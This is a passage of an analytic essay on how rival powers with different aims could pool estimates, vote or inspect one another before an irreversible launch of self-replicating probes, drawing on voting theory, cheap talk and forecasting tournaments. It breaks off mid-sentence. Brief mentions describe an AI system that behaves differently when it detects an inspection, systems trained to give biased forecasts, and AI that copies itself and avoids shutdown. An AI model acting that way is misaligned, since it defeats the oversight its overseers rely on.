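Every power has a reason to receive evidence, since accurate information it gets for free can't make its own decisions worse on average, but it may have no reason to provide any. If four powers oppose a launch and learn that the probes are safer than the fifth fears, they would rather the fifth didn't find out, and they might misreport what they know. Bostrom and colleagues add that disclosure may itself be the step in dispute. Proof that the probes work might show others how to build them. This adds one more chance of a mistake among like-minded powers, but when aims differ, it may give the probes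 to the power that most wants a launch.

### Learning from others' restraint

A power that can't see its rivals' evidence can still learn something from their reluctance. How much it should learn depends on how far their aims might differ from its own.

Take a power with no offset. Its prior for V has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation). Its own reading of V is +1, with an error variance of 1, so it estimates V at 1/2. It then learns that another power, whose errors are just as large, values the launch at −1. The revised estimate is

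estimate of V = (1 − w) / (2 + w)

where w = 1 / (1 + the variance of the other power's offset). The weight w measures how much the other power's valuation counts as evidence about V. If the two share the same values, the offset has no variance, w is 1, and the estimate falls to 0. If the other power's offset has a mean of zero and a variance of 3, w is 1/4 and the estimate falls only to 1/3. The refusal now says less about V, because it may reflect what the other power wants. In this case the first power should still launch.

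Having more rivals can make up for some of this. If four such rivals all value the launch at −1 and their offsets are independent, the estimate falls to 0, so together they count for as much as one like-minded power. If the four share an interest and therefore have the same offset, the estimate falls only to 0.3, and together they are barely more informative than one of them alone.

Sometimes a rival's refusal is even a reason to launch. Suppose the first power knows that its rival's offset is −2, perhaps because the rival stands to lose territory. If the rival values the launch at −1, it opposes the launch less than its interests alone would lead it to. It must have read V as +1, so the first power should raise its own estimate to 2/3.

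So a power has a selfish reason to take others' restraint seriously, though only after discounting it. But it has to decide for itself how much to discount. A power eager to launch can always dismiss its rivals' objections as merely self-interested, and if it sets the variance of their offsets high enough, nothing they do will change its mind.

The formula also assumes that every power knows its own offset. *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2025) gives an example with three voters who don't, which carries over easily to three powers. A launch will bring two of them a gain of 2 each and the third a loss of 3. Each is equally likely to be the loser, so the launch's expected value to each is +1/3. If one power then refuses because it has learned that it will lose, the other two can infer that they will win, which raises the launch's expected value to each of them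 from +1/3 to +2.

### Reasoning from decisiveness

A power that reasons from decisiveness asks what it would mean if nobody else launched. The earlier calculation for a launch that is either good or bad adapts Feddersen and Pesendorfer's (1998) analysis of juries. *Convicting the Innocent* showed that a jury that must be unanimous to convict may become more likely to convict an innocent defendant as it gets larger. A juror's vote to acquit makes a difference only if all the others vote to convict, and a juror who assumes that they will has reason to doubt her own evidence.

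If 15 powers each receive a signal that is right 75% of the time, and the threshold is one half, a power with a favourable signal should launch only about 15% of the time. If all the powers do this, the chance that a bad launch goes ahead is about 43%, compared with 99% if each follows its signal.

The threshold depends on how a power weighs a mistaken launch against a missed opportunity, which is a matter of values. The calculation gives all 15 powers the same threshold.

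A jury example in *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999) shows how much this matters. Any one of 12 jurors can convict the defendant alone, just as any one power can launch. Each juror's evidence is right 80% of the time, and each wants a conviction only if the probability of guilt is above 90%. As a result, nobody ever votes to convict. If the other eleven will acquit whatever they have seen, a juror with evidence of guilt learns nothing from their votes and remains only 80% sure.

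Twelve equally cautious powers would likewise never launch. If one power's threshold is lowered to 70%, it launches whenever its own evidence is favourable, which happens 20% of the time when the launch is bad. If its threshold is 10%, it launches even on unfavourable evidence, because there is still a 20% chance that the launch is good. Reasoning from decisiveness doesn't stop it, because it knows that the other eleven would have held back whatever their evidence was.

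The same thing weakens the inference for powers with moderate thresholds. In the earlier case of five powers with 75% reliable signals, suppose a power with a favourable signal sees the other four hold back. If all four would have launched on a favourable signal, it should put the chance of a good launch at under 4%. If two of them would never launch on any evidence, their holding back gives no evidence about the launch, and the chance is 25%. If none of the four would ever launch, the chance is 75%, the same as from the power's own signal alone.

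Adding powers raises the risk of a bad launch when their thresholds vary. In *Jury Verdicts and Preference Diversity*, Gerardi (2000) found that a large jury whose members are uncertain about one another's preferences almost never convicts if it has to be unanimous. One reluctant juror can prevent a conviction in his model, just as one keen power can end everyone's restraint. A large enough group of powers with varied thresholds will therefore almost certainly launch, whether or not the launch is good. By contrast, if every power's threshold is one half and signals are 75% reliable, the risk of a bad launch levels off at about 42% as powers are added.

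People seem capable of this kind of reasoning. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, which used juries of three and six, many participants voted to convict under a unanimity rule even when their own information pointed towards innocence. A power also has good cause to reason this way, since doing so improves its decisions by its own standards and requires no enforcement. But after correcting its estimate of V, it will still add its full offset or use its own threshold.

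### A designated decider

Bostrom and colleagues joke about letting the tallest decide. That rule would be tolerable in their case because their actors all want the same thing, so an arbitrary decider would still pursue the shared goal, though it might make ordinary mistakes. If values differ, the tallest power pursues its own goals, and the others have to hope they can live with the result.

They also might not choose the best forecaster. Suppose one power predicts perfectly but has an offset of +1.5, while another has ordinary errors and no offset. At V = −1, the perfect forecaster always launches and the other launches 16% of the time, so powers without an offset would be right to prefer the second power even though its forecasts are worse.

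Drawing lots to choose the decider would be fairer, but it would not appeal to the keen power, which can gain 0.5 by launching now. In a lottery, it would have a one-in-five chance of being the decider, and the other four would certainly hold back, so its expected gain would be only 0.1.

### Voting without errors

Among powers that share the same values, a vote does better than a designated decider because a single bad estimate is not enough to decide the outcome. If nobody makes errors, that advantage disappears, and the vote is only a way of choosing between competing interests.

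Suppose all five powers know exactly what a launch would do. One would gain 2 and the other four would lose 1 each, for a total loss of 2. The vote is four to one against, which blocks a harmful launch that the first power would have carried out alone.

Now suppose the keen power would gain 7, while the others would still lose 1 each. The total is a gain of 3, but the vote is again four to one against. If gains and losses are comparable between powers, the vote now blocks a launch that would have done more good than harm. (The keen power could offer the others compensation, but that would be a bargain and not a vote.)

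| Gain to the keen power | Loss to each of the other four | Total | If the keen power decides | If the majority decides |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 2 | 1 | −2 | Launch | No launch |
| 7 | 1 | +3 | Launch | No launch |

Changing the size of the required majority wouldn't help. Weitzman's supermajority rule allows for harms known to be larger on one side, but the votes here are identical, so any rule that permits the launch with a gain of 7 also permits the one with a gain of 2. A majority can also approve a launch that harms the group overall. If three powers would each gain 1 and two would each lose 5, the launch would pass three to two and leave the group worse off by 7.

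### Voting with errors and opposed interests

In practice the powers would have both errors and offsets. Political economists have asked when an election produces the result that voters would choose if they all knew the facts, a property they call full information equivalence. This is a modest standard, since a vote could meet it perfectly and still block the launch with a gain of 7 because an informed majority opposes it.

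The classic result, from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information* (1997), is encouraging. In their model, a large electorate chooses between two candidates, and each voter has some noisy information about a fact that affects everyone. As the electorate grows, the share of voters whose choice depends on their private information shrinks towards zero. Those voters are still enough to settle the outcome, and the winner is the one the electorate would have chosen if all its information had been common knowledge.

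Voters in this model can want different things, but the same news cannot make a candidate better for one voter and worse for another, as Kim and Fey (2005) point out in *The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences*. The formula V + b + d meets this condition, because each offset is fixed and good news about V raises every power's valuation. A launch might not meet it. If faster probes would let some powers claim territory at the expense of the rest, a successful speed test would be good news for some and bad news for others.

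Kim and Fey's model includes "matchers," who want candidate 0 in one state of the world and candidate 1 in the other; "nonmatchers," who want the reverse; and partisans, who want the same candidate in either state. An uninformed voter whose vote breaks a tie can no longer assume that the informed voters on the other side share her interests. Kim and Fey found equilibria in which the less popular candidate almost certainly wins in one state of the world, leaving up to two-thirds of the electorate dissatisfied.

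*Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Bhattacharya, 2013) shows that an election works under any voting rule if, whenever beliefs about the facts change, a randomly chosen voter is more likely to switch towards one particular alternative than away from it. If this condition fails, many voting rules have equilibria that very probably produce the wrong result.

The condition can fail even when strong evidence that the probes are fast would turn more powers in favour of a launch than against it. Suppose such evidence would turn three of the five powers in favour and two against, but the two would change their minds on weak evidence and the three only on strong evidence. A small change in beliefs would then move powers only away from the launch, and the condition would fail.

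In a later paper, *Condorcet Jury Theorem in a Spatial Model of Elections*, Bhattacharya (2021) considers a city that votes on a tax to build a school before anyone knows which of two districts will get it. Residents of the chosen district will benefit and the others will lose. In models of this kind, he finds three types of equilibrium in large electorates. Only one reliably produces the informed majority's choice. In the other two, the safer option wins whatever the facts are. Bhattacharya suggests that this may help explain why Australian voters have approved only 8 of 44 constitutional amendments, though voters may simply have opposed the rest.

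Restraint would normally be safer than launching, so this kind of failure might protect the powers from a disaster. It might also stop them from doing something that most of them would want if they knew the facts. In the example from Ali and colleagues, three powers vote on a launch that will benefit two of them, and each has a small chance of finding out privately whether it will win or lose. In one equilibrium, every power that has learned nothing votes against the launch, although it is worth +1/3 to each of them on average.

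As before, an uninformed power's vote matters only if the other two are split. In this equilibrium, only a power that knows it will win votes for the launch, and the one voting against is probably just uninformed. The remaining winner is about equally likely to be either of the uninformed powers, so the launch is worth half of 2 minus half of 3, or −0.5, to each of them. As a result, when none of the three has learned anything, which is the most likely case, they all vote against it. In another equilibrium, the uninformed powers vote in favour, so the outcome depends on what they expect of one another.

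Most of these theorems concern electorates that grow without limit, whereas five powers are a committee. A small group can talk before voting, and according to *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting*, deliberation can make the voting rule irrelevant among jurors whose preferences are sufficiently similar. A small group can also form blocs. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) cites a proof that, with only two types of voter who want opposite things, there may be no equilibrium that is safe from groups of voters changing their votes together. But *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (2025) describes results in which strategic voters with different preferences still reach the informed majority's choice. Voting can therefore still combine evidence when interests are opposed, though less reliably.

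### Who gets a vote

Adding a voter who shares the others' values mainly adds an estimate, but when values differ, the choice of electorate may decide the result. Bostrom and colleagues propose a vote among those able to take the step, but note that some actors may be unable to take it only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means. If ten powers could have built probes and only the three that wanted to launch did so, those three would vote unanimously to launch. Bostrom and colleagues also consider extending the vote to everyone affected, who might number in the millions and almost all be opposed.

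The case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, shows how a wider electorate can favour action. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he should not release them, while many outsiders might have voted for the leak. Some of this disagreement may have been about the likely consequences, but officials and the public also had different interests in keeping the secret.

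There is also a case for excluding some powers. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on a geoengineering project when one of them intends to go ahead whatever the result, so the vote binds only the other four. They suggest that it may be unfair to let this nation influence the others without making the same sacrifice, and that excluding it might encourage compliance. If the nations share values, excluding it would also discard a useful estimate, but if it is well informed and simply wants the project, its vote adds nothing to what the others know.

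If the powers can't organise a vote, each could imagine one and launch only if it thinks a majority would approve. This still corrects for error if a power realises that it is more optimistic than the rest. If their values differ, each power has to predict what its rivals want as well as what they believe, and then put their wishes ahead of its own.

### Two grounds for compliance

A power might follow any of these procedures to correct its own mistakes. Learning from other powers' evidence and restraint helps it get what it wants, and so does reasoning from decisiveness. Even obeying a vote can be a form of self-correction, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". A power may remain convinced that V is positive and still recognise that a majority of like-minded powers is right more often than it is.

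The other ground is that the procedure is fair or useful to everyone who follows it. This is the only ground left when every d is zero and the powers differ only in values, because the outvoted power has made no mistake for the vote to correct.

A rule can benefit everyone even though it goes against each of them at some point. Suppose five powers face five decisions, and each power in turn gains 2 from a launch while each of the others loses 1. If everyone acts alone, each power gains 2 once and loses 1 four times, for a total of −2. If all obey a majority vote, nobody launches and each ends at 0. All five would benefit from adopting the rule beforehand, though each would be tempted to break it when its turn came. If the gain were 7, each power would end at +3 without the rule and at 0 with it, so none of them should want a majority vote.

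This argument assumes that the powers take turns being the one keen to launch. If it is always the same power, that power loses every vote and has nothing to gain from the rule. A single launch could also secure so many resources that the power behind it would no longer need the others' restraint. That power might still follow the rule out of fairness, as friends do when they let a vote decide where to eat, but only if it cares about fairness.

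Moral theory doesn't close this gap. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people with quite different theories, including rule consequentialists, could accept their norms. A rule consequentialist follows the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. But two powers with different ideas of a good consequence could both reason this way and arrive at different rules, one favouring majority votes and the other a right to expand.

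Armstrong would reply that powers seldom have to work out such rules from scratch. He thinks institutions and traditions adapt to past problems, so society can cope with a good deal of individual error. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. Courts, markets and politics even make use of people's biases by setting them against one another. He also expects grudging acceptance from states in negotiations, which suggests that such institutions can work without full agreement on values.

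Such institutions have been built quickly before. Bostrom and colleagues recount that in 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. But these were colleagues who presumably all wanted the research to continue safely. Bostrom and colleagues note that national laws may only recreate the problem between countries, because the country that most likes an initiative will be the most likely to permit it.

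Armstrong's confidence also depends on later checks, and there would be none after a launch of self-replicating probes. One exception he makes is for rare disasters, such as the escape of an altered flu virus. When critics challenged experiments that alter such viruses, he writes, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with priorities close to their own, and naturally defended their own field. Their critics could reasonably doubt both the risk estimates and the motives behind them. A power that consulted only its own AI systems and its allies before launching would give its rivals the same reasons to doubt its estimates and motives.

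## Whether powers with different aims can learn each other's estimates

A power that distrusts a rival's stated reasons can look at what the rival does instead, but conduct is a poor guide. Suppose a launch has a probability p of going well in a power's judgment. The power launches if

p × gain > (1 − p) × loss

where the gain is what it wins if the launch goes well and the loss is what it suffers if the launch goes badly. Three powers with the same gain might compare as follows.

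| Power | Chance of success | Gain | Loss | Chance of success × gain | Chance of failure × loss | Choice |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Confident | 95% | 1 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.5 | Launch |
| Tolerant | 80% | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Launch |
| Cautious | 80% | 1 | 10 | 0.8 | 2 | Hold back |

The confident power and the tolerant power both launch, like powers B and C in the earlier table. Only the confident one would hold back if it saw the evidence behind the others' estimate of 80%.

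An observer would struggle to tell the confident power from the tolerant one by watching how they react to news. Each power launches only if its odds of success multiplied by its ratio of gain to loss come to more than 1, and this product is 1.9 for the confident power and 2 for the tolerant one. Suppose a new test gives a result that is two and a half times as likely if the launch would go badly as if it would go well. The products fall to 0.76 and 0.8, so both powers call off the launch, although the confident one now puts the chance of success at 88% and the tolerant one at 62%. Any news whose strength they agree on will change both products by the same factor. To tell the powers apart, the observer would have to show the confident one something the tolerant one already knew, and would therefore first have to find out what each knew.

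### Inferring beliefs from bets

Economists usually measure beliefs by offering bets. Someone who will pay up to 30p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains presumably thinks rain is about 30% likely. This works only if a pound is worth the same to her in the rain as in the sun. When it isn't, her utility is state-dependent, and her bets reflect a mixture of what she believes and what she wants.

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman whose husband is completely paralysed by a neurological illness. She privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together. If it were worth three times as much, she would bet as though his chance were 25%, and nobody could tell from her bets that her real estimate was lower.

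*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), an earlier version of the same paper, formalizes, for two possible states, Cowen and Hanson's point that any probability fits the same choices if one changes the utilities to match. This holds even if the person's utility doesn't depend on the state, because her choices alone can't show that it doesn't. Aumann raised the difficulty in letters to Leonard Savage, who had developed the standard theory of inferring probabilities from choices. Savage conceded that it was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

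Some theorists have replied that the true belief doesn't matter, because any matching pair of probabilities and utilities predicts the same choices. That is enough for a power that only wants to know whether its rival will launch, but a power that wants to learn from the rival's forecast, or to know whether a briefing would change the rival's mind, needs the true belief. Tsakas makes the same point about an investor who asks a property expert where house prices are going. The investor wants to use the expert's belief in her own decisions, not to predict whether he will buy a house.

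Tsakas's solution is to ask about something else, which he calls a proxy. Suppose a report rates a power's probes as reliable, and everyone knows there is a 50% chance that the report is pure noise. The power estimates how likely it is that the report was noise if the probes turn out to be reliable, and how likely if they turn out to be unreliable, with a bet attached to each estimate. Once the power knows whether the probes work, it has no further stake in whether the report was noise, so its desires don't affect how it bets.

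Suppose the answers are 40% and 80%. Their weighted average must be the known 50%, so after hearing the rating, the power must think the probes are 75% likely to be reliable. The chance that the probes are reliable and the report is noise is then 40% of 75%, or 30%. Dividing by the 50% chance of noise gives 60%, the chance that the probes are reliable if the report is noise. Noise is not evidence, so 60% is also what the power believed before it heard the rating.

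The method's assumptions are much easier to satisfy than the usual ones, but it was designed for people who care about the bets and not about what the experimenter does with their answers. If a power expects its rivals to act on its answers, a modest bet would not outweigh its interest in what they do. The bets also can't pay out until someone finds out whether the probes are reliable, and in the case of a launch that may be too late.

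### Why a power might misstate its reasons

A power that wants territory can benefit from claiming to be concerned about extinction instead. Rivals who share that concern may assume the power knows something they don't and raise their own estimates of what a launch is worth. They would have no reason to revise their estimates if the power said it wanted more land. A claim about the distant future also can't be tested for a long time.

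A power may also present an objection based on its estimates as one based on its values. If its forecast of disaster rests on a secret sensor or a stolen document, it can protect the source by objecting on principle. It then doesn't have to defend its objection against new data, and others may feel obliged to respect the principle. A power that hopes to be compensated for restraint also has a reason to exaggerate how much it wants to launch.

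Powers can misread one another without any deceit. On the issues Americans consider most important, most of them seem to agree about which results are desirable and disagree about which policies would produce them. That fits Mulligan's view that most political disputes resemble the doctors' disagreement over a treatment. But people don't necessarily see their disputes this way. Someone who thinks her facts are self-evident will struggle to explain why anyone opposes her, except by supposing that they want something worse.

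Researchers can test whether a disagreement rests on values or estimates with a conditional survey, which asks people whether they would still support a policy if they believed it would have a particular bad effect. If they would drop the policy, their support depends on an estimate that the effect won't occur. This is close to the full-information test for a difference in values, and it is easy to run on voters, who have little reason to answer strategically. But a power has a strong incentive to say it would cancel a dangerous launch, even if it wouldn't, because it can keep denying that the launch is dangerous.

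The answer is more informative if it is binding. Suppose each power must agree in advance not to launch if the probes fail a test that is right 90% of the time. The confident power and the tolerant power would both agree, because a failure would deter them anyway. A power that gave the launch the same 80% chance but stood to lose only 0.1 if it went badly would want to launch even after a failure, so the promise would constrain it. Such a rule still doesn't separate beliefs from utilities, but it does identify the powers that no likely evidence would stop, which may be what their rivals most need to know.

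### What unchecked talk can convey

The simplest way to learn a rival's estimate is to ask. Aumann's agreement theorem assumes that each actor's true opinion has become common knowledge, and Bostrom and colleagues note that whatever makes data difficult to share can also make this difficult. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the standard analysis of how much a listener can learn from a speaker who wants something different. It studies cheap talk, meaning statements that nobody can check and that have no direct effect on payoffs.

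Suppose one power operates a sunshade and can set it anywhere from 0 to 1. A second power, the adviser, has better measurements and knows which level would suit the operator best. The operator knows only that this level is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. The adviser always wants slightly more shade than would suit the operator best, by an amount b called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual level and the one it wants.

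If the operator believed every number it heard, the adviser would add b to the true figure. The operator would learn to subtract b, the adviser would add more, and precise numbers would soon be uninformative. Vague statements can remain informative, because the adviser can exaggerate only by moving to the next category, which may overshoot what it wants.

With a bias of 1/20, three statements can be credible. The adviser says "low" if the best level for the operator is below 0.13, "middle" if it is between 0.13 and 0.47, and "high" if it is above 0.47. The operator responds with the midpoint of the category, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. An adviser who knows that the best level is 0.10 would itself like 0.15. Saying "low" would result in a level 0.08 below what it wants, while "middle" would result in one 0.15 above, so it tells the truth. The categories get wider towards the top because this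 adviser is tempted to claim that more shade is needed.

The limit of three follows from a condition on the boundaries. At each boundary the adviser must be indifferent between the two neighbouring statements. As Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives for this example, this makes every category 4b wider than the one below it. If N categories are to fit between 0 and 1, and the lowest is to have any width at all, then

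2bN(N − 1) < 1

| Bias (b) | Most statements that can be credible | Share of the operator's uncertainty (variance) removed |
|--|--|--|
| 1/100 | 7 | 96% |
| 1/20 | 3 | 81% |
| 1/10 | 2 | 63% |
| 1/5 | 2 | 27% |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | None |

If only one statement can be credible, it tells the operator nothing. With a bias of 1/4, even an adviser who knew that the best level was 0 would gain nothing by saying "low" rather than "high". These are the best cases. There is always another equilibrium in which the operator ignores the adviser, who therefore has no reason to say anything meaningful.

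The adviser also suffers from this. With a bias of 1/20, its average loss is more than seven times what it would be if it could commit to reporting the exact truth. A power with a modest bias would therefore do better on average if its rivals could detect its lies.

A launch is harder to discuss than a sunshade because the answer is either yes or no. Suppose the power that controls the launch has no offset and thinks V is normally distributed around −1, with a standard deviation of 1. An adviser who knows V and has an offset of +0.5 will recommend launching whenever V is above −0.5. V averages +0.14 in those cases, so the recommendation is worth following. An adviser with an offset of +1.5 will recommend launching whenever V is above −1.5, where the average is about −0.5, so a sensible listener will ignore it. The break-even offset is about 0.7, above which the adviser's knowledge of V is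 of no use to anyone else.

### Questions on which a biased power can be trusted

A power with a strong bias on one question may have none on another. Wolitzky describes an example by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer wants at most one. The seller doesn't mind which good it sells, so the buyer can believe it when it says which is better. The chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain. Similarly, nobody should trust a claim that launching is safe from a power determined to see a launch, but its rivals might trust it to say which of two probe designs is safer.

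Wolitzky doubts that such honesty is robust. The seller tells the truth only because it is exactly indifferent between the goods, and a slight preference for selling one of them could determine what it says. A power that already had a factory for one of the designs would have such a preference.

Asking several powers can also help. If two of them have the same satellite data, the operator can compare their answers and, if they differ, choose a level that is very bad for both. Each power then tells the truth as long as it expects the other to. This requires a level that is bad for both powers whatever the facts are, and there may be no such level if they want opposite things. Both powers must also know the same fact, whereas the case for pooling evidence is strongest when each knows something different.

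*Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees* (Li, Rosen and Suen, 2001) considers members who each have their own evidence and must make a joint decision. Their information is worth pooling, but members with conflicting preferences exaggerate. Suppose the five powers agree to launch if the average of their reported readings is above zero, and four of them honestly report readings that average −1. The fifth can cause a launch by reporting anything above +4. A power that opposes the launch and expects this will report −20, and soon the reports contain no information.

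Li and colleagues found that voting limits the damage from exaggeration. A vote reduces each member's detailed evidence to a coarse ranking, which loses information but caps how far anyone can overstate their case, so some information gets through. Members also reason as if their own vote will decide the outcome, which makes them more cautious about casting it.

In the earlier calculation with both errors and offsets, honestly pooling evidence before a vote lowered the risk of a bad launch only from 9% to 8%. Powers that can't trust one another's reports would therefore lose very little by voting without pooling evidence first.

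### Evidence that rivals can check

This changes if a power can stay silent but can't lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such verifiable disclosure to 1981 work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. In the simplest case, others can infer everything a power knows even if it stays silent.

Suppose a power has tested its probes and holds a certified score, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. It wants its rivals to think well of the probes. If the rivals took silence to mean an average score of 50, every power with a score above 50 would publish. The rivals would then take silence to mean a score between 0 and 50, averaging 25, so every power with a score above 25 would publish too. The same reasoning repeats until only a power with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. The rivals therefore learn the score however far apart their aims are, even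 though the power would often have preferred to hide it.

The argument fails if the power might not have run the test. If its rivals think there is a 50% chance that it didn't, it can hide any score below about 41, because they will treat silence as no worse than a mediocre score. Even if they are 90% sure that it ran the test, it can hide scores below 24.

Differing priors create another difficulty. *Disliking to disagree* (Hoffmann, Khalmetski and Le Quement, 2018) analyses a sender that only wants to avoid appearing to disagree with the receiver, perhaps because the two have to reach a compromise afterwards. The sender doesn't want to push the receiver in any particular direction. Suppose the sender thinks the probes are 90% likely to be reliable, while the receiver thinks 30%, and the sender may have the result of a test that is right 70% of the time.

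| | Sender | Receiver | Gap |
|--|--|--|--|
| Before the test | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| After a pass | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
| After a failure | 79% | 16% | 64 points |

A failure would lower both estimates, but the receiver's by more, which would widen the gap. In equilibrium the sender reveals a pass and conceals a failure. If the sender had started at 70%, either result would have narrowed the gap and it would have revealed both. Hoffmann and colleagues show that a more reliable test makes full disclosure possible for a wider range of priors. They also show that concealment can backfire, leaving the two sides further apart on average than full disclosure would. Diplomats who avoid awkward findings to keep talks friendly may be making this mistake.

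### How far inspection of AI systems would help

Rivals can't inspect a human leader's private estimate, but if an AI system makes a power's forecasts, they could in principle rerun the system on the same data and check whether it gives the answer the power reported. Records of the system's work could also show which tests it had run. This may be the greater benefit, because the power could no longer withhold results by claiming to have none.

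Checked forecasts would also let rivals learn more from a power's conduct. If they could confirm that a power puts the chance of success at 80% and it launches anyway, they could infer that it considers failure less than four times as bad as success is good. At 95%, they could infer only that it considers failure less than 19 times as bad. Rivals cannot separate a power's beliefs from its utilities when both are hidden, but knowing one lets them put limits on the other.

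Inspection has several weaknesses, though. A power can prove that a particular system made a forecast, but it can hardly prove that it isn't secretly using another system's forecasts instead. It could also train the system to make optimistic forecasts before the inspection, and inspectors would then accurately confirm a biased figure. A capable system may recognise an inspection and behave differently while it lasts. Rivals may also want to inspect the system's aims, which is harder than inspecting its forecasts because nobody can yet reliably read an AI system's aims from its internal workings.

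A refusal would be hard to interpret, too. If most powers opened their systems to inspection, a refusal would look suspicious, just as silence about a test score does. But an honest power might also refuse, because access could let a rival copy the system or find its weak points. Most likely, rivals could check a power's data and test results but would have only cheap talk about its aims. Inspection that catches only some lies is still useful because it creates a penalty for lying, and economists have found that such penalties can make communication more informative than cheap talk alone.

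AI systems that exchange estimates already exist. *MediHive*, a 2026 design for answering medical questions, has several AI agents post their answers where all the agents can read them. Each agent counts the answers for itself. If no answer has enough support, for example 80%, the agents spend a couple of rounds challenging one another's arguments with evidence before combining their conclusions. The design needs no central manager, which would suit powers that don't want to put anyone in charge. But the agents all want the right answer and read the same evidence, so they resemble Mulligan's doctors. A test relevant to rival powers would give each agent private evidence and a different stake in the outcome.

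### Forecasters who failed to persuade one another

Disputes about AI itself provide the best evidence on how far people converge when they have little to gain from deceit. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people on the risks facing humanity. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, 80 of them were experts in relevant fields and 89 were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The organisers rewarded participants for persuading others as well as for forecasting. The experts put the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters at 0.38%. *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), the institute's report, found minimal convergence during the tournament.

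Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if the participants had been Bayesians carefully weighing the evidence, but is less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will embarrass them soon. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The same participants overestimated how worried the others were.

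The institute followed this up with a smaller, more intensive exercise in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), reports the results. Over eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, read background material, talked online and by video, and looked for cruxes, or questions whose answers would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant 31.

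| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|--|--|--|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

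Even the small shift among the worried participants had little to do with the sceptics. Three of the six who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain it either. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points only to about 21.5. The groups' estimates of severe harm over a thousand years were much closer, so a good deal of their disagreement was about timing. The rest seemed to come from general outlooks. The sceptics started from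 the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others.

These differences in outlook seem to come more from priors than from values. The question was about a probability, and nobody could gain a launch by distorting the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues do allow that motives unrelated to evidence may have played a part, and one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The exercise was also a hard case because it had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, and most of the evidence that would settle the matter is decades away.

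Track records have not shown whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Everyone had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But the experts had been less accurate on green technology, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with views about long-term risk, so a power's short-range forecasts would be weak evidence for its judgment of a million-year launch.

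The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, although the participants had barely persuaded one another. Powers could likewise act on a median without agreeing with one another, as long as each reported its estimate honestly. A median is also harder to manipulate than a mean, because one extreme report has little effect on it.

Elsewhere, exchanges have changed more minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scientists who had run joint studies with their opponents. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that both theories had evolved a bit. Unlike forecasters of the year 2100, these scientists could run an experiment together.

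Beliefs that people seem to hold for emotional reasons can also respond to facts. Psychologists have often assumed that evidence can't persuade believers in conspiracy theories because the theories meet some psychological need. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which talking with an AI that offered evidence tailored to the person's theory reduced belief substantially and durably. The study found that this also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human. So a stubborn power may still be open to persuasion, even if it has an obvious motive for its belief, because it may not yet have heard an answer to its actual reasons.

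Some of the forecasters thought their disagreement hardly mattered for policy. One saw no reason to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die, since both were far too high.

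## Unanimous support that rests on opposite beliefs

Those forecasters could agree on a policy because they all wanted to avoid the same disaster. Powers that want opposite things may also agree on a policy if each expects it to produce the result it wants.

Suppose X and Y consider settling a territorial dispute by a contest, such as a short war between their machines. The winner would gain 1 and the loser would lose 3. If either backs out, both stay at 0. Each power gives itself a 90% chance of winning, so each expects

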